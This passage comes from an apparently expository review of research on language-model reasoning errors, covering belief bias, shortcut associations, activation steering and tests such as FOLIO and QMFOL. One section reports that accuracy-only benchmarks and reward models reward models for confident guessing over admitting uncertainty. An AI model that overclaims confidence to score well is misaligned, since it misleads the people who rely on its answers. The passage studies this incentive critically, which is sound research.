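If the options are "entailed", "contradicted" and "undetermined", C is 3 and the multiplier is 4/3. If no model of that type could judge answers better than a coin toss, the misjudgment rate would be 1/2 and at least two thirds of the verdicts would be wrong, the same error rate as random guessing. If some model of that type could judge perfectly, the bound would be zero and would not imply any errors.

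The theory is most informative about arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, because no pattern connects a person to a date. Logical validity follows general rules, which a model can learn, so the theory doesn't imply any particular rate of bad inferences. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to models that are poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which was further trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

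### Familiar associations

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking, although that would leave the car at home. They argue that short distances usually appear with walking in text, and that this association outweighs the fact that a car wash needs a car.

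They formalize the idea with what they call a latent key-task model. A *key* is a feature of the prompt that stands out, and a *task* is the kind of problem that the key brings up. "50 meters" leads to the task of choosing transport by distance, and so to "walk". "Car wash" leads to the task of working out what the errand requires, and so to "drive". The probability of an answer adds up the contributions of all such paths:

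P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Here z is the prompt, y the answer, k a key and t a task. P(k, t | z) is the weight of a path after the model processes the prompt, and the last term is the probability of the answer along that path. Each path also has a starting weight, π(k, t), which reflects how often the key occurs in the training text and how often the task occurs with it.

Hu and colleagues then consider two competing paths, a correct one and a shortcut that is more common in training. They make three assumptions:

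- Only the two keys matter, and nothing in the prompt changes their weight relative to each other (Assumption 3.1).
- The same is true of the two tasks, once the key is fixed (3.2).
- Each path almost never leads to the other's answer, and the shortcut path is at least as confident in its answer as the correct path is in its own (3.3).

Their theorem states that the shortcut answer is then at least roughly as probable as the correct one:

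P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ [π(shortcut) / π(correct)] × [confidence of shortcut / confidence of correct] ≳ 1

If the walking path were four times as common in training as the car-wash path, and the model were equally confident in both, it would recommend walking about four times as often as driving.

Most of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. The shortcut is more common in training by definition, and Assumption 3.1 prevents the prompt from shifting the balance between the keys, so only training frequency can decide the outcome. In the hospital example, the assumption would mean that adding the premise "no clinician is a contractor" to the prompt makes the model no less likely to treat Mara as an agency nurse. The argument therefore assumes that models ignore premises in this way, which is the point in question.

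Hu and colleagues expect the assumption to hold when the two keys rarely occur together in training. If the training data contains many texts that mention both distances and car washes, the model may have learned which one matters, and the theorem no longer applies. A more general version of the theorem lets the prompt multiply or divide the weight of any path by up to some factor B. Shortcuts are then certain to outweigh the correct paths if they are more than B² times as common, or more than 100 times if B is 10. Hu and colleagues don't measure B or the training frequencies, so the theorem gives conditions under which shortcuts outweigh the correct paths but not how often those conditions occur.

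The proof also has a gap. It drops a factor that compares how much of each key's training text belongs to the two tasks, on the grounds that the factor is bounded. But a bounded factor can still be well below 1, in which case the correct answer could be the more probable one. Assuming that the two tasks account for nearly all the uses of both keys would close the gap.

The theory makes the testable prediction that models will make mistakes even when they have the relevant facts, and that the mistakes will follow the stronger association. Hu and colleagues built two tests, together called TrapQA. One has 2,925 questions about scientists with similar careers. Each question gives two names and a description that fits both people, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until it says that the person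 never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. Models could not search the web. Error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on its low reasoning setting, to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

The models made many of these errors despite knowing the deciding fact. Hu and colleagues also asked about that fact separately, as in "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" On its low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly for both scientists in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong person in 19% of those cases. More reasoning reduced Claude's overall error rate from 23.90% to 6.22%, though Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.50% to 3.15%.

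When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the errors almost disappeared. Six of the eight combinations of model and setting made none, and the highest error rate was 3.38%. This result is relevant to hallucinated inferences because the profiles act as premises. The models nearly always used the deciding fact when the prompt contained it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prompt can't change their answers. The errors in the original version seem to come mainly from failing to recall a known fact at the right moment.

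In all eight cases, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. This also counts against the simplest version of the theory, that models favor whatever is most common in their training text, because it predicts the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the low setting erred 17% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 34% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular award, job or university rather than fame in general. That may be right, but nobody can check it without access to the training text, and such a link would be easy to find after the fact for almost any error.

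The other test has 500 questions about everyday decisions, each with two options. In one question, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to pull a trailer's breakaway switch and check its brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini helped write the questions for the scientist test, so its low error rate there should be treated with some caution.

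The everyday test is closer to reasoning from premises, since the prompt describes the situation, but the right answer often depends on something unstated. Answering the trailer question correctly, for example, requires assuming that the tester needs the trailer at the pad. Hu and colleagues deliberately removed questions that made the constraint too explicit, so some errors may reflect a missing assumption rather than a bad inference. They also chose questions with tempting shortcuts, so the error rates don't indicate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. The rates alone also don't show that the shortcuts caused the mistakes; showing that would require matched questions without the shortcuts. Experiments on content effects come closer to that comparison because they vary how believable a conclusion is while keeping its logical form the same.

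### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models, like students taking an exam, guess when they don't know the answer because a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a point. They examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. Developers choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so over time they favor models that guess.

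Reward models, which score answers during post-training based on people's preferences, may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

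In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured the incentive on 4,326 short factual questions. They had each of four leading models answer twice, and kept the answer only if the model judged the two responses consistent. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy, the usual measure, from 49% to 42%. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, however, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern. Accuracy scores can therefore penalize a useful safeguard, though the experiment didn't measure how much of the models' guessing comes from developers pursuing those scores.

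Applied to reasoning, the account predicts that models will overclaim most when they are unsure and when a test gives no credit for leaving a question open. Whether it can also explain false caution depends on how the test scores "unknown". The proof that guessing is always the better strategy assumes that declining to answer scores zero. In a three-way logic test, however, "unknown" is a possible answer and gets full credit when the claim is undetermined. A model that can't settle a question on such a test should still guess, and its best guess may be "unknown".

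Suppose a model assigns a claim a 45% probability of being undetermined by the premises, 40% of being entailed and 15% of being contradicted. Answering "unknown" has the highest expected score, but it is false caution if the premises entail the claim. A test with many undetermined claims would encourage this mistake, and a test with few would encourage overclaiming. The theory is consistent with both errors, including the overuse of "unknown" found in some logic experiments, but it can't predict either without details of the scoring and the mix of questions.

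Penalties for wrong answers could also encourage false caution. If the confidence threshold t is 0.75, a model that is 70% sure the premises entail a claim scores best by declining to answer. It could honestly reply "I don't know", but "the premises don't settle it" would be false. A scoring rule that gives both replies the same credit doesn't discourage the false one.

Some evidence suggests that the wording of a prompt affects caution more than the stated penalty does. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, although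 the higher threshold should have made the models more cautious. When forced to answer, the models were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so at 91% abstention they must have declined many that they could have answered correctly.

Larger models may behave differently, since the four leading models in the 2026 experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose. Moon also cites two findings more directly about false caution. Ling and colleagues (2026) found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions made models abstain too often, and Che and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a model for abstaining during training can make it always abstain.

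## Experiments that set plausible content against logical form

Crossing validity with believability gives four kinds of argument. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
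| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The arguments about roses and mice have the same form, and in neither do the premises entail the conclusion. Anyone who accepts the first and rejects the second must be responding to something other than form. The argument about whales can prompt the opposite error, rejecting a conclusion that the premises do entail. It also has a false premise. Every valid argument with a false conclusion must have one, so an experiment can't make the conclusion of a valid argument false while keeping all its premises true.

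### Belief bias in people

In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard reported that people often judge an invalid syllogism valid when they find its conclusion believable, a tendency called *belief bias*. A time limit makes the bias stronger, but haste can't fully explain it. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* that the bias also appears when people take their time and reason aloud from the premises.

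Russin and colleagues ran an experiment with 99 people. Each question listed eight statements about the weights of nine animals, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", in scrambled order. Participants had to say which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The statements matched the animals' real weights for 49 participants and followed a shuffled ranking of the animals for the other 50. The second group was less accurate, particularly when the correct answer contradicted the animals' real weights.

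The errors also followed a different pattern in each group. When the statements matched reality, people did better on animals that were far apart in the order, presumably because they could compare a very heavy animal with a very light one without using the premises. When the order was shuffled, people were slower and less accurate on animals that were far apart, since each extra place meant another step through the statements. Russin and colleagues conclude that people use two strategies, recalling the answer and working it out from the premises. Belief bias occurs when the two strategies give different answers and people choose the one they recalled.

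### Familiar statements and common words

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether memory influenced the inferences of LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, which are now several generations old. They started with pairs of sentences in which the first entails the second, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the first sentence with a random one about the same person and place, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion was as familiar as before, but the premise no longer supported it.

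The models still accepted many of these conclusions. LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to accept an unsupported conclusion if it had called that conclusion true when asked about it separately. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. McKenna and colleagues call this *attestation bias* because they theorize that the model has seen the conclusion attested in its training text. They did not search that text, so the experiment shows only that a model is more likely to accept conclusions it calls true, not why it calls them true. About one in ten of the random premises did support the conclusion, by accident.

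GPT-3.5 also missed more valid inferences when it could not rely on remembered facts. McKenna and colleagues took valid inferences, such as the one from "India exports tons of rice" to "India exports rice", and replaced the names. "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies" still entails "Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies". GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rarely mentioned names, and 55.3% with frequently mentioned ones.

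A second bias, *relative frequency bias*, is a tendency to accept conclusions whose wording is more common than the premise's. This shortcut could work fairly well, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". To test for the bias, McKenna and colleagues used random premises and placeholders such as "location X", so that the models had no familiar facts to recall. LLaMA was 1.6 times, GPT-3.5 1.8 times and PaLM 2.0 times as likely to accept an unsupported conclusion when its wording was more common than the premise's.

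These shortcuts can make a model look much better at inference than it is. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on examples where relying on familiarity gave the right answer and 10.8 on examples where it gave the wrong one. LLaMA scored 65.5 and 8.1, and PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. The two groups contained different sentences, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

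### Measuring the content effect

Syllogisms allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can put different words into the same form. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi combined the 64 possible pairs of premises with ten sets of nested terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They wrote one version of each combination with a true conclusion and one with a false conclusion, making 1,280 syllogisms. They then had ten open models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge the validity of 30% of these syllogisms. Each model answered both directly and after writing out its reasoning in a chain of thought.

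The results for two of the models, in percent correct, were:

| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.00 | 98.67 | 97.33 | 95.31 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.92 | 93.10 | 60.92 | 92.50 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.50 | 86.64 | 90.83 | 99.10 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.04 | 100.00 | 97.06 | 99.90 |
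| Overall accuracy | 81.62 | 94.60 | 86.54 | 96.70 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

The last row measures how much plausibility helps when it agrees with the logic and hurts when it doesn't. If A stands for accuracy on one category, the formula is:

content effect = ½ × [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

For Qwen2.5-32B answering directly, the first difference is 100.00 − 60.92 = 39.08 points and the second is 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points. Their average is 34.81 points, or 0.348. The score would be 1 for a model that judged purely by plausibility and 0 for one that ignored it. A model that always answered "invalid" would also score 0, because the formula compares valid arguments only with valid ones and invalid only with invalid.

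When answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with true conclusions but only 2% of those with false conclusions. Accepting an invalid argument is a hallucinated inference. The model also rejected 39% of the valid arguments with false conclusions and none of those with true ones. Qwen3-14B rejected just as many valid arguments with false conclusions, but it accepted only 9% of the invalid arguments with true ones. Plausibility affected judgments of valid arguments more than judgments of invalid ones in nine of the ten models, and affected both equally in the tenth, Qwen3-32B. In this experiment, belief had a larger effect on whether models rejected valid arguments than on whether they accepted invalid ones.

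Chain of thought reduced the effect in nearly every model. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with chain of thought. The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose effect was already small at 0.063 and was 0.064 with chain of thought. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little because each category in the test set has only about 100 arguments. The figure of 0.014 for Qwen3-14B is slightly off, since the accuracies printed above it give 0.018 and the paper's appendix reports 0.017.

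The study assumes existential import, so some of the arguments it labels valid are invalid in modern logic. In one of the paper's examples, the premises are that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, and the conclusion is that some dogs are cats. A model that consistently rejected such arguments would lose about as much accuracy on the plausible versions as on the implausible ones, so its content effect should hardly change.

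### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the effect in the models' internal activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. At each layer, they recorded the activations just before the model gave its verdict. They averaged them over all the arguments the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted:

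validity direction = mean(judged valid) − mean(judged invalid)

A *plausibility direction* came from a separate task in which the models labeled single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", true or false. Both calculations used the models' own answers, even when they were wrong, because the aim was to capture what the models classify as valid or true.

The validity and plausibility directions were similar. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity between the two was 0.53 to 0.64 (the paper's text gives the lower end as 0.48). For comparison, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed directions for two other yes-or-no judgments, whether a request is harmful and whether one word names a broader category than another. Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and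 0.13.

Similar directions might not affect a model's answers, so the next experiment used *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while it runs. In the later layers, adding the validity direction changed nearly all "invalid" verdicts to "valid", and subtracting it did the reverse. The plausibility direction had a similar effect on validity verdicts in some layers. In nine of the ten models, it reversed more than three quarters of them at one or more layers, and in Qwen3-4B it reversed about half.

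This shows that steering along the plausibility direction can change a verdict on validity, but it is less certain that the direction affects verdicts without steering. Bertolazzi and colleagues extracted both directions from the point just before the model outputs "valid" or "invalid" in one task and "true" or "false" in the other. The component the directions share could be a general tendency toward approval, which would reverse verdicts in both tasks without carrying any information about the world. The control judgments don't fully rule this out, because "harmless" and "broader category" are not obviously forms of approval.

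Across models and prompts, more similar directions tended to accompany larger content effects, with an increase of about 0.056 for each extra 0.1 of similarity (p = 0.017). But chain of thought sharply reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so something else must explain why written reasoning helps. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They suggest that models connect validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises, but they didn't test this.

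If the overlap causes the bias, removing it should reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activations in the plausibility task from those in the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations while it judged arguments directly. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072. Accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%, so the model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly between plausible and implausible conclusions. In Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and the reported accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. The 96.70% figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to the model's chain-of-thought accuracy.

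According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) found a group of components in a language model that handles syllogisms by passing information between the terms. Other components, which encode beliefs about the world, interfere with this group. On this account, the model has a mechanism for logical form, but the mechanism's output gets mixed with the encoded beliefs.

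Russin and colleagues tested whether recall and reasoning use separate mechanisms by removing parts of a model, which shows what the model depends on and not just what can influence it. In Qwen3-32B, they found a direction that encodes the order of US states by population and erased it from every layer. The model became worse at comparing states from memory but no worse at reasoning from stated premises. They then disabled 32 of the components that attend to the premises during reasoning, which impaired reasoning but left memory almost unaffected. In small networks they had trained themselves, erasing a familiar order also removed the bias toward it when the premises reversed that order. This is more direct evidence that remembered content causes the bias, though only in networks built for the experiment.

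### Obligations and ontologies

Content effects also appear in reasoning about what people must or may do, which Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one valid pattern, if it is not obligatory to do something, then it is acceptable not to do it. The inference is as valid for caring for one's children as for eating breakfast, although the premise about children contradicts common sense. GPT-4o, answering directly, was right on 94.0% of the questions that agreed with common sense, 87.3% of those with made-up words and 72.3% of those that contradicted common sense.

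Ozeki and colleagues report the opposite pattern for one of their five models, Phi-4, with 75.9% on questions that agreed with common sense and 88.0% on those that contradicted it. These two figures were almost certainly swapped. The other models' percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 200 questions of the first kind and 220 of the second, but Phi-4's do so only if they are swapped. With that correction, all five models scored higher on questions that agreed with common sense.

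The effect was weaker on two-premise arguments about obligations. GPT-4o scored 83.1% when the content agreed with common sense and 78.8% when it didn't, Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.3% on both, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on content that contradicted common sense. Ozeki and colleagues also found content effects in inferences about what is certain or possible. Chain of thought helped less than it had for syllogisms. On the simpler inferences about obligations, it raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy by only about one point and lowered Phi-4's by four. Some of the errors are debatable. GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" entails "You can choose to take care of your health", because "can choose to" suggests that one may also choose not to, and many readers would agree.

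Results on ontologies show why a drop in accuracy on false content isn't always belief bias. In *Assessing Logical Inference Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Hosokawa, Chakraborty and Morita (2025) tested language models on the rules of RDF Schema, a simple ontology language for the web. One rule uses a property's *domain*, the class of things that can have it. If the domain of "residence" is Person, anything with a residence is a person. The models applied such rules to real facts, altered versions of those facts, and strings of random characters. Hosokawa and colleagues compared the models' conclusions with those of a conventional reasoning program, using F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

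On the hardest task, which required choosing and combining three rules, GPT-4o scored 0.89 with real facts and 0.71 when all the names were shuffled without keeping class names and property names in their proper places. It scored 0.88 with random characters, and also 0.88 with false facts that did keep the names in their proper places. Renaming the shuffled items to follow the usual conventions, such as a capital letter for a class, raised the score to 0.82. GPT-4o seems to have relied more on what the names looked like than on whether the facts were true.

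GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, sometimes added premises that were not in the prompt. One prompt stated that the domain of "residence" is Person and that Camille Leblanc-Bazinet's residence is Boulder, Colorado. The model correctly concluded that she is a person, but it also concluded that Boulder is a "Residence". That second conclusion would require a rule about what kind of thing a residence must be, and the prompt contained none. The extra conclusion is fairly harmless in conversation, but it would be an unsupported entry in a database.

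### Stronger reasoning models

The effect has nearly disappeared on short syllogisms in the strongest models tested. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed and when they conflicted. The gap was 0.8 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.9 for GLM-4.6. All four were right on at least 97% of the syllogisms where logic and belief conflicted.

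Poddar and colleagues also report much larger gaps in weaker models, up to 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but these figures exaggerate belief bias. The researchers classify conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so the arguments where logic and belief "agree" are mostly invalid (64 of 82, judging by the totals), and those where the two "conflict" are mostly valid (58 of 78). A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of belief, would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its gap probably comes from a tendency to call arguments invalid.

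A fairer test in the same experiment is whether a model's verdict stays the same when nonsense words replace the meaningful ones. The verdict stayed the same for 99.2% of arguments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 97.1% with GPT-OSS-20B, 81.0% with Llama 3.3 70B and 75.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure too, content made very little difference to the best models.

GPT-5 gave similar results in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026). It had to decide whether the statements in a syllogism could all be true together and, if so, draw a diagram of overlapping circles. It decided correctly in 255 of 256 cases when the terms were ordinary words and in all 256 when they were long random strings, so familiar words caused at most one error. However, its explanation was wrong in 16 of the 255 cases it decided correctly. *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (2026) reports that an older model,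 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 95.6% accurate with symbols, 85.8% with content that agrees with belief and 79.2% with content that conflicts with it.

SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, held a 2026 competition on the content effect, on the grounds that nobody had an effective solution. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the main English task with a program that reduced each syllogism to its form and looked the form up in a list of the 24 valid ones. This keeps belief out of the verdict, but because the language model no longer judges validity, the score reveals little about how the model itself reasons. When Kartáč and colleagues had the small model Qwen3 4B judge validity by itself, it was 84% accurate with a content effect of 14.7 points. Replacing the sentences with logical formulas didn't help. Accuracy was 79% and the effect was 20.2 points, perhaps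 because the formulas still contained meaningful names.

Small effects in the contest are hard to interpret because the main test had only 191 syllogisms and a gap in either direction counts as bias in the official measure, so random errors alone produce a positive score. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would show an average effect of about 2.3 points. Only four entries on that task had an effect too large to attribute to chance.

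Near-perfect scores on two-premise arguments also leave little room for a bias to appear. In November 2026, Russin and colleagues still found the effect with longer chains of premises, which are more demanding. They gave language models statements that ranked real things, such as US states by population, in either the true order or the reverse, and asked questions that required combining several statements. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, they were more accurate with the true order in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Models that had learned the true order better did worse when the premises reversed it, as one would expect if a familiar association interfered with reasoning from the premises.

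Giving the models more room to reason raised accuracy on the reversed order in 98 of the 110 combinations, and questions that spanned more statements needed more reasoning. But writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the premises. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model receives the premises that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds. These premises leave open whether any cows are birds. Asked to reason step by step about a conclusion that separates cows from birds, the model labels the argument a classic example of valid deduction.

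## Experiments in which the correct verdict is known

Most of the syllogism experiments allowed only two answers, valid or invalid, so a conclusion counted as invalid whether the premises contradicted it or left it open. A test with three possible answers, usually "true", "false" and "unknown", can distinguish false caution from its opposite, *overclaiming*, which is answering "true" or "false" about an undetermined claim. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these errors. On a test with 100 *settled* claims (entailed or contradicted) and 100 undetermined ones, a model that always answered "unknown" would score 50%, and so would one that got every settled claim right but never answered "unknown".

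### False caution on FOLIO

Huang and colleagues, whose method compares a model's answers about a claim and its negation, report both kinds of error. According to FOLIO's answer key, the premises settle 135 of the 204 claims and leave 69 open. Asked one question per claim, GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" for 41.5% of the settled claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 72.6%. They gave definite answers to 8 and 13 of the undetermined ones. These counts, worked out from the published percentages, also show how the method changed the errors:

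| | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, with negation | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one question | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, answered "unknown" | 56 | 49 | 98 | 72 |
| Settled, true and false swapped | 10 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Undetermined, answered "true" or "false" | 8 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| All errors | 74 | 65 | 118 | 104 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was cautious, but its definite answers were still unreliable. When asked one question per claim, it gave only 50 definite answers, and 20 of them were wrong.

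The method accepts the model's verdicts on the claim and its negation if they fit together and at least one is definite. Otherwise it continues:

- If either verdict was "unknown", the model reconsiders that question, and has to name the missing premise if it still answers "unknown".
- If only one verdict is now definite, it fixes the other.
- If both are still "unknown", the model answers yes or no to whether the premises entail the claim, and again for the negation. One yes and one no give a verdict, and any other combination leaves the claim "unknown".
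- If both verdicts are definite but incompatible, such as "true" for the claim and for its negation, a final prompt shows the model both and asks it to choose.

The method took an average of 4.4 calls per claim for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude gave 84 definite answers instead of 50, with 22 more right and 12 more wrong. Huang and colleagues did not compare the method with asking the same question four or five times and taking the most common answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. But extra calls don't always help. An earlier three-call version left GPT-5.2's accuracy on 500 training examples unchanged at 63.2%.

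The prompt didn't let the models write out their reasoning, which limits what we can conclude from all these figures. Some FOLIO claims take several steps to settle, and a model may miss a proof it would have found by writing out the steps. The prompt didn't encourage caution, since it told the models not to answer "unknown" just because they were unsure of their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues warn against reading either model's score as the best it can do.

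FOLIO's answer key also contains mistakes. *LINC* (2023), which pairs a language model with a theorem prover, reports faults in 22 of the same 204 examples. In eight, the label disagrees with what the formulas imply, and in ten, the number of formulas doesn't match the number of premises. In a later audit, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Brunello, Curaba and colleagues corrected 17 labels and found that FOLIO's labels differ from a solver's verdict on its own formulas 18% of the time.

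Huang and colleagues gave their models those formulas, so even a model that reasoned perfectly would have been marked wrong on some questions, and some of the "unknown" answers were probably right. But if the 18% rate applies to the release they used, about 37 labels conflict with the formulas, too few to explain all of GPT-5.2's 56 cases of false caution or Claude Sonnet 4.5's 98.

### Generated premises

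One way to get a more reliable answer key is to start from the logic and write the English afterwards. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, used a program to build sets of rules as formulas, along with a claim whose verdict was known from the construction. DeepSeek V3.2 then turned the formulas into English sentences about food, animals, universities or mathematics. As a check, it also translated the sentences back into formulas, and a theorem prover had to reach the original verdict. The result was 2,880 problems, divided equally among entailed, contradicted and undetermined claims. The error rates of four of the models, in percent, were:

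| Model and reasoning setting | Entailed, answered "unknown" | Contradicted, answered "unknown" | Undetermined, answered "true" or "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, off | 22.7 | 87.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 12.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 0.6 | 4.5 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 1.9 | 30.0 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

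With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 was more cautious than GPT-5.2 had been on FOLIO. With reasoning on, nearly all of the caution disappeared, and overclaiming fell too. Much of the false caution on FOLIO therefore probably came from the ban on written reasoning. Even with reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort often made both errors, and DeepSeek V3.2 overclaimed on about one in six undetermined claims.

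All the models answered "unknown" more often for contradicted claims than for entailed ones. This may be partly because of how the test builds the claims. An entailed claim is typically a general rule that follows from the premises, while a contradicted claim describes an exception to such a rule. In one problem, the premises imply that no animal that has webbed feet and lacks stripes builds nests, but the claim is that at least one does. To reject the claim, a model has to derive the rule and then notice that the animal would break it. GPT-5.4, on high effort, answered "unknown" because the premises don't directly state that no animal can have all three properties, although they do imply it.

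In one example of overclaiming, DeepSeek V3.2 had to judge the claim that no natural number is a Mersenne number, and one premise was that every natural number is a multiple of 2. It reasoned that Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1 and are therefore odd, so none can exist if every number is even. The definition is correct, but it isn't one of the premises, so the test counts the claim as undetermined. Someone who counts definitions as premises would agree with DeepSeek.

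Artificial premises like these let researchers change one feature at a time. When Zheng and colleagues added 20 irrelevant rules, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 68% to 55%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 99.7% to 98.8%. A failure also shows that a model can go wrong even when the relevant facts are all on the page and nobody disputes what they mean. (The check on the wording isn't perfect, since DeepSeek V3.2 translated in both directions and could have made the same mistake twice.)

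Such tests cannot show how often a model will go wrong in ordinary use, because the overall score depends on the mix of questions. GPT-5.4 without reasoning was right on 11.9% of the contradicted claims, 92.0% of the undetermined ones, and 60.3% of the whole test. Changing the proportions could produce almost any score between 11.9% and 92.0%, and there is no reason to think that real questions split into equal thirds. Real questions also rest on unstated assumptions, which generated problems are designed to exclude.

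### GPT-5.4 and the entailed "no"

In April 2026, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 also tended not to reject contradicted claims when they tested it on ontologies. They generated 30 small customer databases from one template and asked 180 questions about them, such as whether a customer with a recorded spend of 500, below the VIP threshold, is an active VIP. The answer is "no", because the ontology allows each customer only one spending figure.

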